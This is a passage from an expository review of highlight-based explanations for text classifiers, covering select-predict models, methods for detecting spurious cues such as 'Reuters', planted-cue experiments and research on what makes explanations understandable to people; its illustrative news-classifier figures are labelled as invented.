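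Their fix, PLMR, selects words earlier, using the first seven layers as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. Two of the selector's layers discard irrelevant words in stages, so these words stop influencing the rest. During training, the predictor also receives the full text, and an extra loss term penalises highlights that predict the label worse than the full text does.

With 10% of the words highlighted, PLMR raised F1 over the basic BERT model from 25.2 to 56.8 for appearance, from 32.0 to 64.0 for aroma and from 29.7 to 50.2 for palate. The best earlier BERT method scored 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1. Most of the gain remained when Yuan and colleagues removed the extra loss term, which supports their view that the selector was the main problem. F1 fell when they gave the selector many more or many fewer layers.

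Yuan and colleagues describe the predictor's input as only the selected words. In an ordinary BERT, however, the later layers receive vectors that already contain information from the whole text. If the same is true of their model, words outside the highlight can still affect the decision, so the highlight may not be a faithful explanation.

### Repairs and their limits

#### Checking the words left behind

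When a selector uses punctuation or filler as a code for the label, the real evidence stays in the unselected words. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second predictor, which predicts the label from those words alone. The selector's training loss rises unless this complement predictor does worse than the main one by a set margin, so a selector that highlights only commas is penalized for leaving "superb" unselected.

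This check produced the recovery in the third row of the earlier accuracy table. On the shorter descriptions of appearance, where the selector again received a predicted label, the check reduced the complement predictor's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6% and the main predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points. With the check, two people who saw only the unselected words said they couldn't tell the sentiment of 54.0% of the texts, compared with 43.5% for the original select-predict model.

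Yu and colleagues prove that a highlight meeting their conditions on sufficiency, leftover information and length achieves the lowest possible loss. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample showing that such a highlight can still misrepresent how the predictor decides. A selector can highlight all the useful words and also include a code, such as the first word for "positive" and the first two for "negative". Nothing useful remains outside the highlight, so the complement predictor fails as intended, while the main predictor relies on the code instead of the useful words. Including the useful words even makes the highlight look more reasonable.

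#### Attacking the code

Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a network that picks words from the same review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If a full stop has come to mean "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on "superb", the attacker will rarely find that word in a negative review. Training alternates between two steps:

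- **Attack.** The attacker adjusts its picks so that the predictor gives the opposite of the true label.
- **Correction.** The predictor learns to answer 50:50 on the attacker's picks, while it and the selector continue their normal training.

Some negative reviews contain genuine praise, which the attacker can exploit, but Liu and colleagues show that this does limited harm. If a positive phrase is equally common in both classes, the predictor's training target is 1 when the selector picks the phrase from a positive review and 0.5 when the attacker picks it from a negative one. The predictor's output therefore settles at (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, and it still predicts "positive". Its confidence is higher if the phrase is rarer in negative reviews.

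The same arithmetic applies to a full stop, which suggests that the method discourages codes but doesn't rule them out. A full stop used as a code would also settle near 0.75. If the selector picks "superb" from 100 positive reviews and the attacker finds it in five negative ones, confidence in "superb" would be (100 + 2.5) / 105, or about 0.98. Training would then favour the real word because it gives a smaller error.

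The results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues added the correction to the basic model and tested it on three aspects of beer at three highlight lengths. F1 rose in all nine settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. For hotel service it rose from 33.5 to 47.1. The attacker often succeeded against the uncorrected model, but only about half the time after the correction, which is no better than chance. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the smallest gains may not be reliable. F1 measures how well the model's highlights agree with people's, and the example of "disappointed" shows that they can agree without revealing the reasons for the model's prediction.

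#### Understanding the selector

Zheng and colleagues argue that no restriction on the highlight can ensure that it explains the decision while the selector remains opaque. They describe a model in which an ordinary classifier reads the full text and makes a decision. A selector then shows the three most positive or most negative words, depending on that decision, and a final predictor reads those three words and agrees. Every highlight would look excellent and an attacker would find no meaningless code to exploit, but readers still wouldn't know how the classifier reached its decision.

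They also tested whether people can learn how a selector behaves. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The highlight still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. For the first model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

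The study undermines the claim that select-predict models are interpretable by design, although an unstable highlight doesn't prove there is a code, since a text may contain several equally good reasons. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come before the decision, with a selector that people can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same diagnosis but would make the decision openly first, as in predict-select-verify, because a hidden early decision is so hard to exclude. Their approach is more practical for now because it requires less of the selector, but the highlight can then serve only as supporting evidence.

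### Selectors built from language models

Recent work has improved selectors without removing their incentive to encode the answer in the highlights. Dai and Goebel train a small BERT-based model to copy both the highlights and the predictions of a larger one, which eases the chicken-and-egg problem and makes the small model more accurate. In one film review, criticism of a television adaptation had misled the small model, which corrected its answer after learning from the larger model's highlights. But copying also passes on flaws. Zheng and colleagues had already noted that a new selector could learn a hidden decision by imitating an old one, and would then appear not to make one.

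*MIL-BERT* (2026), a method for classifying very long texts, offers performance guarantees for idempotent selectors, which return the same words when run again on their own selection. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't by itself prevent a selector from using a code to signal the label. A selector that reduces a positive review to a full stop will return the same full stop the second time.

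A more direct solution is to reward the selector for finding the right evidence. *ClueWeaver* (2026) does this for questions about long stories. One language model, the Finder, decides which passages contain clues, and a second model reasons only from those passages. The Finder's reward depends on whether its choices match passages labelled as evidence in the training data, so choosing a meaningless passage does not increase its reward. But the method needs labelled evidence, and a selector trained to match such labels could still base its decision on "Iran" while highlighting "disappointed".

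Explanations written in sentences have a similar problem. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studies language models that judge answers and give reasons for their verdicts. When training rewarded only correct verdicts, the quality of the reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below that of a model also rewarded for its reasons. The two models' verdicts remained similarly accurate, so measuring accuracy again did not reveal the decline.

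Another approach avoids training a selector and predictor together. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to find the words that influenced a model's answer, then trains the model to name those words when asked for an explanation. Because the model answers before it explains, the selected words can't serve as a code that signals the answer to a predictor. The paper calls its training examples "pseudo-faithful" because the true explanations are unavailable. If the attribution method gives its highest scores to web addresses or copyright lines, the model will learn to name those.

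## Testing whether a highlighted word is evidence, a spurious cue or noise

Anyone who can run the classifier can check each highlighted word, whichever method produced the highlight. Some checks test whether the classifier uses a word. These can identify noise but not a spurious cue such as "Posting", because the classifier does depend on it. Identifying a spurious cue requires evidence from outside the classifier about why the word is associated with the label and whether that association would hold in other data.

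### Six steps in order

1. **Compare the highlight with random ones.** Pick the same number of words at random from the same text, several times, and put them through steps 2 and 3 as well. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, show how much this baseline adds. They deleted 10% of the words from each film-review sentence and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when they deleted the highest-scoring words, but only to 89.2% when they deleted random ones.
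2. **Delete the word, then keep it alone.** These are the tests behind comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Run the classifier on a blank input too, since it may favour one label whatever it reads.
3. **Replace the word with a neutral one of the same type**, such as another news agency for "Reuters". The sentence stays grammatical, so any change in the prediction is more likely to come from the word itself.
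4. **Count the word's labels across the corpus.** A word that is equally common under every label, which Liu and colleagues call a trivial pattern, is not evidence by itself. Repeat the count on a second part of the data, because among thousands of words some will match a label by chance.
5. **Repeat on text from another source.** Check both the count and the classifier's accuracy. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained scored only 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism, far below its 94% on held-out messages, which had the same kinds of header as the training messages.
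6. **Ask whether the link follows from the meaning of the task.** This takes knowledge of the field, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, point out. A hospital's tag on an X-ray may predict the patient's age, but it has no clinical connection with age.

### An invented news article

In this invented example, a classifier sorts news into four equally common topics: Business, Sci/Tech, Sport and World. It gives "Business" a probability of 0.90 for an article about shareholders who sued a chipmaker after its profit fell, and 0.31 for a blank input. The article credits Reuters. Deleting other words one at a time lowers the 0.90 by 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.05.

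| Test (all figures invented) | "profit" | "sued" | "Reuters" | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability when deleted | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Probability from the word alone | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Fall in probability when replaced | 0.19 ("total") | 0.08 ("met") | 0.28 ("AFP") | 0.00 (semicolon) |
| Business share of training articles with the word | 78% | 44% | 70% | 25% |
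| The same share in another newspaper | 75% | 41% | 26% | 25% |
| Does the link follow from what "Business" means? | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Deletion barely distinguishes "sued" from the full stop. Deleting either one changes the probability more than deleting random words does, but the full stop has this effect only because removing it runs two sentences together. Replacement does distinguish them, because a semicolon also separates the two sentences, and replacing the full stop with one leaves the probability unchanged.

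The corpus count separates "profit" from "sued". Lawsuits turn up under every topic, so "sued" is real but weak evidence for Business.

The first four rows give little reason to prefer "profit" to "Reuters". "Profit" has a slightly higher Business share in the training articles, 78% against 70%. But "Reuters" does better on all three tests of the classifier, and a developer who ran only those would call it the best word in the highlight. Testing on the other newspaper distinguishes the two words, because its editors credit Reuters in every section. If that newspaper had also taken mostly business stories from Reuters, step 5 would have missed the problem too. Step 6 would still reveal it, because a newspaper could change its agency without changing the topic of any article.

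### Automating the later steps

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates much of this work. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a word or a sentence length, and writes each one as a small true-or-false program. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each pattern out of a sample of texts without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

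They measure the link between pattern and label with an odds ratio. Suppose the invented training set has 10,000 articles, of which 2,500 are Business, and "Reuters" appears in 500, of which 350 are Business:

odds ratio = (350 / 150) ÷ (2,150 / 7,350) ≈ 8.0

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link between a pattern and a label. A high ratio shows a link in the data, but the classifier may still ignore the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns with a clear link to a label, the edits confirmed that BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio for contradiction was 10.01.

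According to the same procedure, BERT exploited none of the 13 testable sentiment words in two sets of film reviews. BERT may still use words like "superb", because an edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review favourable will usually leave or add other praise, and the classifier should respond to that in much the same way. A useful supplement to step 6 is therefore to reword the text without changing the correct label. Changing "sued" to "took to court" should make little difference, whereas changing "Reuters" to "AFP" makes a large one.

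A person still has to judge whether the cues this procedure identifies as spurious really are. On online comments labelled for toxicity, it confirmed ten patterns as spurious cues that both models used. Six contained words for demographic groups, and relying on those words is a real fault in a toxicity classifier. But another was derogatory language, which is surely part of what makes a comment toxic.

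### How deletion and replacement can mislead

Deleting words leaves unnatural text, which can change a prediction by itself. This problem is worse when a test deletes more words. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points on three tasks, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does on average, lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Testing a word by deleting it is therefore fairly safe, but testing it by keeping only that word deserves much less confidence because nearly all the text is removed.

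A language model can fill the gap with a likely word instead, but this has its own flaw. One method asks BERT for likely words, runs the classifier on each and averages the results by how likely BERT considers each word. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" itself a 98% chance of filling the gap. Suppose the classifier's probability is 0.90 with "stepping" and 0.40 with any other word:

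average after replacement = 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.89

The word's measured effect is only 0.01, although changing it would lower the probability by 0.50. (The method works in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, but has the same problem.) When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" in "hot air balloons" stayed near zero. BERT guesses the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, so the problem affects a large share of words. Excluding the original word doesn't fully solve it, because the replacements can also produce text that nobody would write, such as "compressed air balloons".

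Pham and colleagues also found that an attribution method scores better on a test that removes words in the same way it does. When the test deleted words from film-review sentences, a method that scored words by deleting them got 0.424 and the BERT method got 0.473, where lower is better. When the test replaced words using BERT, the BERT method did better, with 0.492 against 0.507. They argue that sufficiency and comprehensiveness share this bias. A highlight chosen by deletion therefore needs a test that doesn't delete words, such as one that uses a hand-picked replacement. Another option is retraining after deletion, as in step 1, although this tests a new classifier rather than the one whose decision needs explaining.

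Changes to the text can also be too mild to reveal much about which words matter. The eli5 tutorial includes a version of LIME that alters at most three characters at a time. Its simple model agreed with the classifier on 99.9% of the altered texts, weighted by their closeness to the original, but mainly because so few of the changes affected the label.

Researchers still use these tests on large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests to six models. It scores a fixed response, whereas earlier work scored a label. Newer language models also write better replacements than BERT, but they still make mistakes. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits that their automatic checker had accepted, 94 had kept the correct label. If a text contains several suspected cues, their system removes them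 together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

### One article is not enough

Even a sound test on one article supports a claim about that article only. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, explain a favourable film review in which RoBERTa's attribution score was 0.48 for "memorable" and −0.02 for "for". A reader might conclude that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words and ignores stop words. Zhou and colleagues turned both conclusions into rules and checked them on other reviews:

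- Words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more. This was true 3.1% of the time. To be true about 90% of the time, the rule had to allow any score above −0.01, which says almost nothing.
- Stop words score between −0.05 and 0.05. This was true 64% of the time, so more than a third had a noticeable effect.

Looking at more examples helped less than one might expect. With ten reviews, only one of the tested methods for drawing a rule was right more than 80% of the time. With 30, using a separate rule for each word did better but produced over 500 rules, too many for anyone to absorb.

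Their own approach is to write a few rules, adjust them on one set of texts and report how often the rules hold on another. Nine rules built from 300 sentences held for 89.4% of the words in new sentences. Rules this loose would be right about three-quarters of the time by chance, so even this careful work gave only a rough picture of the model. The equivalent for the invented classifier would be to replace "Reuters" in a few hundred articles and report the whole range of effects.

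### Planting a cue to test the method

All six steps start from a highlighted word, so they can't catch a spurious cue that the attribution method didn't highlight. Researchers test for such misses by planting a cue in the training data and checking whether the method highlights it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls this approach valuable because it establishes what the model relies on, which human rationales can't do.

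Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2016. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. Each word was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. A simulated user who distrusted these words chose the better of two classifiers more reliably with LIME than with a method that deleted the most influential words.

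Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made the design stricter. They enlarged the training set by 20% with examples in which artificial words determined the label. The label depended on a single word, on two words appearing together, or on which of two words came first. To check that the models had learned the cue, they tested them on texts where only the cue predicted the label. Models trained with the cue scored at least 99.7%, and models trained without it scored 50%.

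These are the shares of planted words that each method ranked at the top for long film reviews. The LSTM is an older network that reads words in order.

| Attribution method | Model | One word | Two together | Two in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
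| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A word's gradient is a list of numbers, and the simplest method in the table measures its magnitude. Gradient × input multiplies those numbers by the word's representation, and integrated gradients averages gradients over steps from a blank input to the full text. The simplest method worked best for BERT but poorly for the LSTM whenever the cue had two words. Results for integrated gradients also depended on the choice of blank input. It found 99% of the single planted words in BERT with one choice and 28% with another.

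Each result comes from a single training run, and real cues are seldom so strong. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested weaker cues in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the actor linked to negative reviews replaced the original one. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the actor linked to positive reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained a cue, the model misclassified every review that named the wrong actor.

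To see whether attribution methods could find the cue, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores of the planted name with those of a random name of the same gender and length, a variant of step 3. LIME separated the two names better than integrated gradients did, and so did their own method, which finds the parts of the network that push towards a label and traces them back to individual words. Switching off those parts reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. The study covered only one small model and one kind of cue, but it shows that a cue too rare to notice in the training data can still decide predictions.

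### Whether people notice a spurious cue

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, a reader of highlights usually doesn't know which word to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues tested readers in 2016, twice with text and once with photographs.

The first text study compared the original newsgroup classifier with a second one, made by removing many of the words that wouldn't generalise. The second classifier did worse than the original on held-out messages, at 88.6%, but much better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Crowd workers who were not machine-learning experts saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Participants were good at picking the better classifier in every version of the study, each of which had 100 participants. They did best with LIME and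 with messages selected to cover many different important words.

In the second study, workers marked words for removal from the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten messages with ten highlighted words, and their choices produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting classifiers, which produced 250 classifiers in the final round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no participant knew those pages existed. Participants also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the roughly 200 words removed, 174 were each marked by at least half the participants.

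For the photographs, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with the regions important to the classifier marked.

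| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the highlights. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that the two text studies had no group without explanations and reported no significance tests. The husky study measured the same students before and after they saw explanations, but they also got a second look at a small set of pictures in which the classifier's two mistakes already pointed to the snow. All three cues were easy to recognise as irrelevant once marked. "Posting", for example, has nothing to do with religion. A less obvious cue, such as "Iran" in a film review, might not strike anyone as odd.

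Adebayo and colleagues ran a more demanding study, again with images. They trained some dog-breed classifiers to depend on a planted signal and asked 200 people whether they would recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had a warning that there might be spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
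|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heat map is the closest equivalent to highlighted words. It lowered the flawed model's rating only to the middle of the scale, so people hesitated but didn't reject the model. Only the group that was warned and shown concept scores rejected it, and those scores require someone to name the suspected concept beforehand.

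Heat maps also gave false alarms, often marking the hospital tag on X-rays even for models that didn't depend on it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) had a similar result in a later experiment with sound recordings. Its explanations located planted coughs well, but also gave a cough some weight in a model trained on clean recordings. That weight may be accurate, since an unfamiliar noise can affect a model that never learned to rely on it. This is another reason to check a suspicious word against the corpus before calling it a learned cue.

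Some of the difficulty may lie with the reader rather than the explanation. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a program to tell from a single explanation whether an image model depended on a planted signal. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on heat maps from models not used in its training, compared with 50% for guessing. The images were simple synthetic shapes, but the heat maps evidently contained information that people often can't see. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

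A developer can make the reader's job easier by choosing which inputs to explain. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the label that the cue favours. For the news classifier, the developer would take the words most strongly linked to "Business" in step 4 and show the highlights for articles that contain them, instead of for a few random articles.

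## What makes an explanation easy for people to understand

Testing often leaves more genuine evidence than people want to read. A classifier may have relied on a dozen words in an article, and someone still has to choose which to highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg faced this problem with predict-select-verify, because many highlights can pass its check for a single decision. They turned to research on how people explain things to one another, especially Miller's (2017) survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller drew on more than 250 social science publications and complained that most designers of explainable systems relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

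Most of this research is about explanations of events, such as why a space shuttle exploded or why a patient feels sick. Highlights explain why a program assigned a label, and some findings are more likely than others to apply to them.

### Contrast

When people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, so the full question is why the fact happened rather than the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

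The philosopher Peter Lipton (1990) turned this into a rule that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the case of the foil. Miller illustrates such explanations with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. In its simple model, flies and beetles both have six legs and two wings, so neither feature explains why the program chose "fly" rather than "beetle". The number of eyes explains the choice, since flies have five and beetles have two.

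An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon (2017), which Miller describes, supports the idea. Some participants described robots, while others explained why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, but those who explained the category focused on features that set it apart.

This criterion probably applies well to highlights, because the robot task was a kind of classification and a classifier has a fixed list of possible foils. The highlighted words should support the chosen label more than they support the foil. If "chipmaker" raises the scores for Business and Sci/Tech equally, it is a poor explanation of why the classifier chose Business rather than Sci/Tech.

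In practice, people often leave the foil unstated. Treating the question as "why P rather than not P?" doesn't help because, according to Lipton, a full answer would have to include every cause of P. So someone has to choose a foil, or an algorithm has to produce a separate highlight for each possible foil. Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. In their view, a person who asks out of curiosity may want a connected account of how P came about, and a contrastive highlight would leave out much of it.

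### A few unusual causes

Most events have too many causes to list. Miller cites the psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Kahneman and Tversky had used the story to study which causes people pick out. In one version, the victim, Mr Jones, took an unusual route home. In another, he took his normal route but left early. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "If only", participants tended to undo the departure from routine in their version.

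Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed that people explain events by citing abnormal conditions. In their example, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is present at every launch, so the seals are the better explanation. Hesslow (1988) similarly argued that a good explanation picks out how something differs from the cases it is compared with. According to Miller, later experiments have supported the abnormal conditions model.

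The start-of-text marker is much like the oxygen, since a language model needs it for every text.

For a highlight, it is more useful to judge how unusual a word is by comparing it with texts that carry the foil's label than by how rare it is overall. "Profit" is common in business news, but it is unusual if Sci/Tech articles seldom mention it. A method that highlighted the rarest words would often mark names and spelling mistakes, and Kahneman and Tversky noted that their participants did not simply undo the least probable event.

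Lipton also argued that necessary causes make better explanations. Suppose some beetles grow long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if they have at least one of two mutations. The temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Comprehensiveness is based on a similar idea. But if a review praises a beer five times, no single expression of praise is necessary, and a strict preference for necessary causes would leave nothing to highlight.

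Miller also warns that statistics make unsatisfying explanations. A student who asks why they scored 50% on an exam won't be content to hear that most students scored about 50%. The warning applies less strongly to classifiers, because a classifier's behavior results partly from the statistics of its training data.

### Simplicity and breadth

Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) tested whether people prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and account for more. In one of their stories, which Miller retells, a woman has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. She may be pregnant, which would explain all three symptoms, or she may have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, which would explain one symptom each. Participants rated the probability and quality of the explanations, and they preferred pregnancy.

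Participants may have been judging only probability, rather than valuing simplicity for its own sake, because having three conditions at once is much less likely than having one if all four are equally common. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated simplicity from probability. Participants in this study read about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels and a Humel infection only the spots. In some versions, Lombrozo also gave figures for how common each disease was, which made the two-disease explanation more likely than the simple one.

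Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 5 aliens has Morad's disease, 1 in 5 has a Humel infection, and 1 in 250 has Tritchet's syndrome. If the first two diseases are independent:

P(Morad's and Humel) = 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25

P(Tritchet's) = 1/250

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) report in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that participants abandoned the simple explanation only when the two-disease explanation was at least ten times as probable. That ratio isn't fixed, since Miller reports that the preference for simplicity weakened when participants received the probability of having both diseases directly, instead of a separate probability for each.

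*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* concludes that people use simplicity to judge how likely an explanation is when they lack clear information about probabilities. Readers of a highlight usually lack this information, so a one-word highlight such as "nice" could seem more likely to be true just because it is short.

Measuring the simplicity of a highlight also requires deciding what to count. Lombrozo counted causes, but highlights are made of words, and two words such as "not disappointed" can form a single reason. Causes can also be counted in different ways. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* describes a measure that includes every cause cited as present, while *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* defines simplicity by the number of unexplained causes.

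The second of these papers also tested 544 adults on different arrangements of causes. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as in the alien story. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. A classifier's label is more like a single effect, so the alien experiments probably overstate how much readers would prefer short highlights. Breadth is even less relevant, because a highlight usually has only one label to explain.

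### When people prefer more detail

Research on everyday questions has found that people prefer more complex explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer describe a study in which Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked why China's population wasn't decreasing after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third combined the two, and participants preferred fuller explanations like this one.

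In the alien story, each extra disease is another guess that could be wrong. But the answers about China present their reasons as facts, so an extra reason makes the explanation more complete. Highlighted words are closer to the reasons in the China example, because readers can see that the words are in the text, although they still have to trust that the classifier used them.

Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In their first study, 286 people read four scenarios, each with either one or three details. In the simple version of one scenario, a university was having a great year because it had entered a national top twenty. The detailed version added excellent graduate employment and a strong new class. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 5.59 for the detailed scenarios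 and 4.95 for the simple ones. The difference is small, but the paper's other studies, in which people wrote and judged explanations, also supported the hypothesis.

If this holds for highlights, no fixed number of words will suit every text, and the mixed review of the book holder will need more highlighted words than a one-line review.

Kulesza and colleagues, whose work Miller also covers, studied explanations of a real learning system that recommended songs, varying how accurate the explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they included. People understood the system best when explanations were both accurate and complete, though these took more effort. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them. This is a reason to avoid very short highlights, which are at best accurate but incomplete.

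### Coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard (1989) proposed a theory of explanatory coherence, with seven principles for how explanations fit with each other and with what people believe. According to the theory, people should accept an explanation more readily if it is consistent with their prior beliefs. For a highlight, consistency with prior beliefs is close to plausibility and carries the same risk of hiding a classifier's faults, so it is safer to aim for highlighted words that fit with each other.

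Rehder's experiments on categories suggest that this second kind of fit matters. Miller gives the example of an animal that can't fly. People would be more willing to call it a bird if it nests on the ground than if it nests in trees, although nesting in trees is more typical of birds. A flightless animal would have trouble building a nest in a tree, so the two features don't make sense together.

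This finding is about assigning things to categories, so it is closer to text classification than the stories about illness are. It suggests that readers will look for a connection between highlighted words instead of just adding them up one at a time. Scattered words such as "sued", "newest" and "half" give them little to connect.

### What the reader already knows

The philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people follow in cooperative conversation:

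- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Hilton argued that explanations follow the same maxims, so people should leave out causes they think the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about George, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They chose causes that the other person didn't know.

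"Nice" is a true and relevant highlight for a positive review, but it breaks Grice's maxim of quantity, because a reader who has seen the label "positive" already knows that the reviewer liked something. The same word would be informative to someone who hadn't seen the label, so whether an obvious word is trivial depends partly on what else is on the screen.

How easy an explanation is to understand also depends on the reader's task. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three studies in which people rated explanations more highly when the explanations supported the inferences their current task required. This fits the case of "Posting", which was useful mainly for debugging.

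### Why readers assume that someone chose the words

Heider and Simmel (1944) showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Participants described the shapes as characters with intentions, emotions and personalities. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people do the same with language models. If a translation system always gives "doctor" a male form, for example, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

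Readers may likewise assume that a highlight contains the words a person would have chosen, even if an attribution method ranked them by score. But the film is only indirect evidence for this, because the shapes' movement could have suggested intention, and Jacovi and Goldberg didn't test how readers interpret highlights.

An experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, also in Miller's survey, is more similar to highlighted explanations. Participants predicted the grades of a student called David after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Those who also received irrelevant details made less extreme predictions, with higher grades for 3 hours and lower grades for 31. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that participants assumed the details were relevant. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the information had been selected at random, and the effect disappeared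 for them.

If readers treat highlights in the same way, trivial ones such as commas could waste their attention and also make "superb" look like weaker evidence than it is. A short note explaining how the software selected the words might prevent this, but that is an extrapolation from predictions about a student.

### Feeling that one understands

People can also misjudge how much they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The effect was much weaker for simple facts, such as countries' capitals, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer.

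Those participants overestimated what they already knew, whereas a reader of a highlight receives an explanation from someone else. The reader may still overestimate their understanding. Tešić and Hahn summarise research showing that giving people an explanation for an event increases their confidence in it. A reader may feel that "profit" makes a Business label clear without being able to say what the classifier would do with another article that mentions profit.

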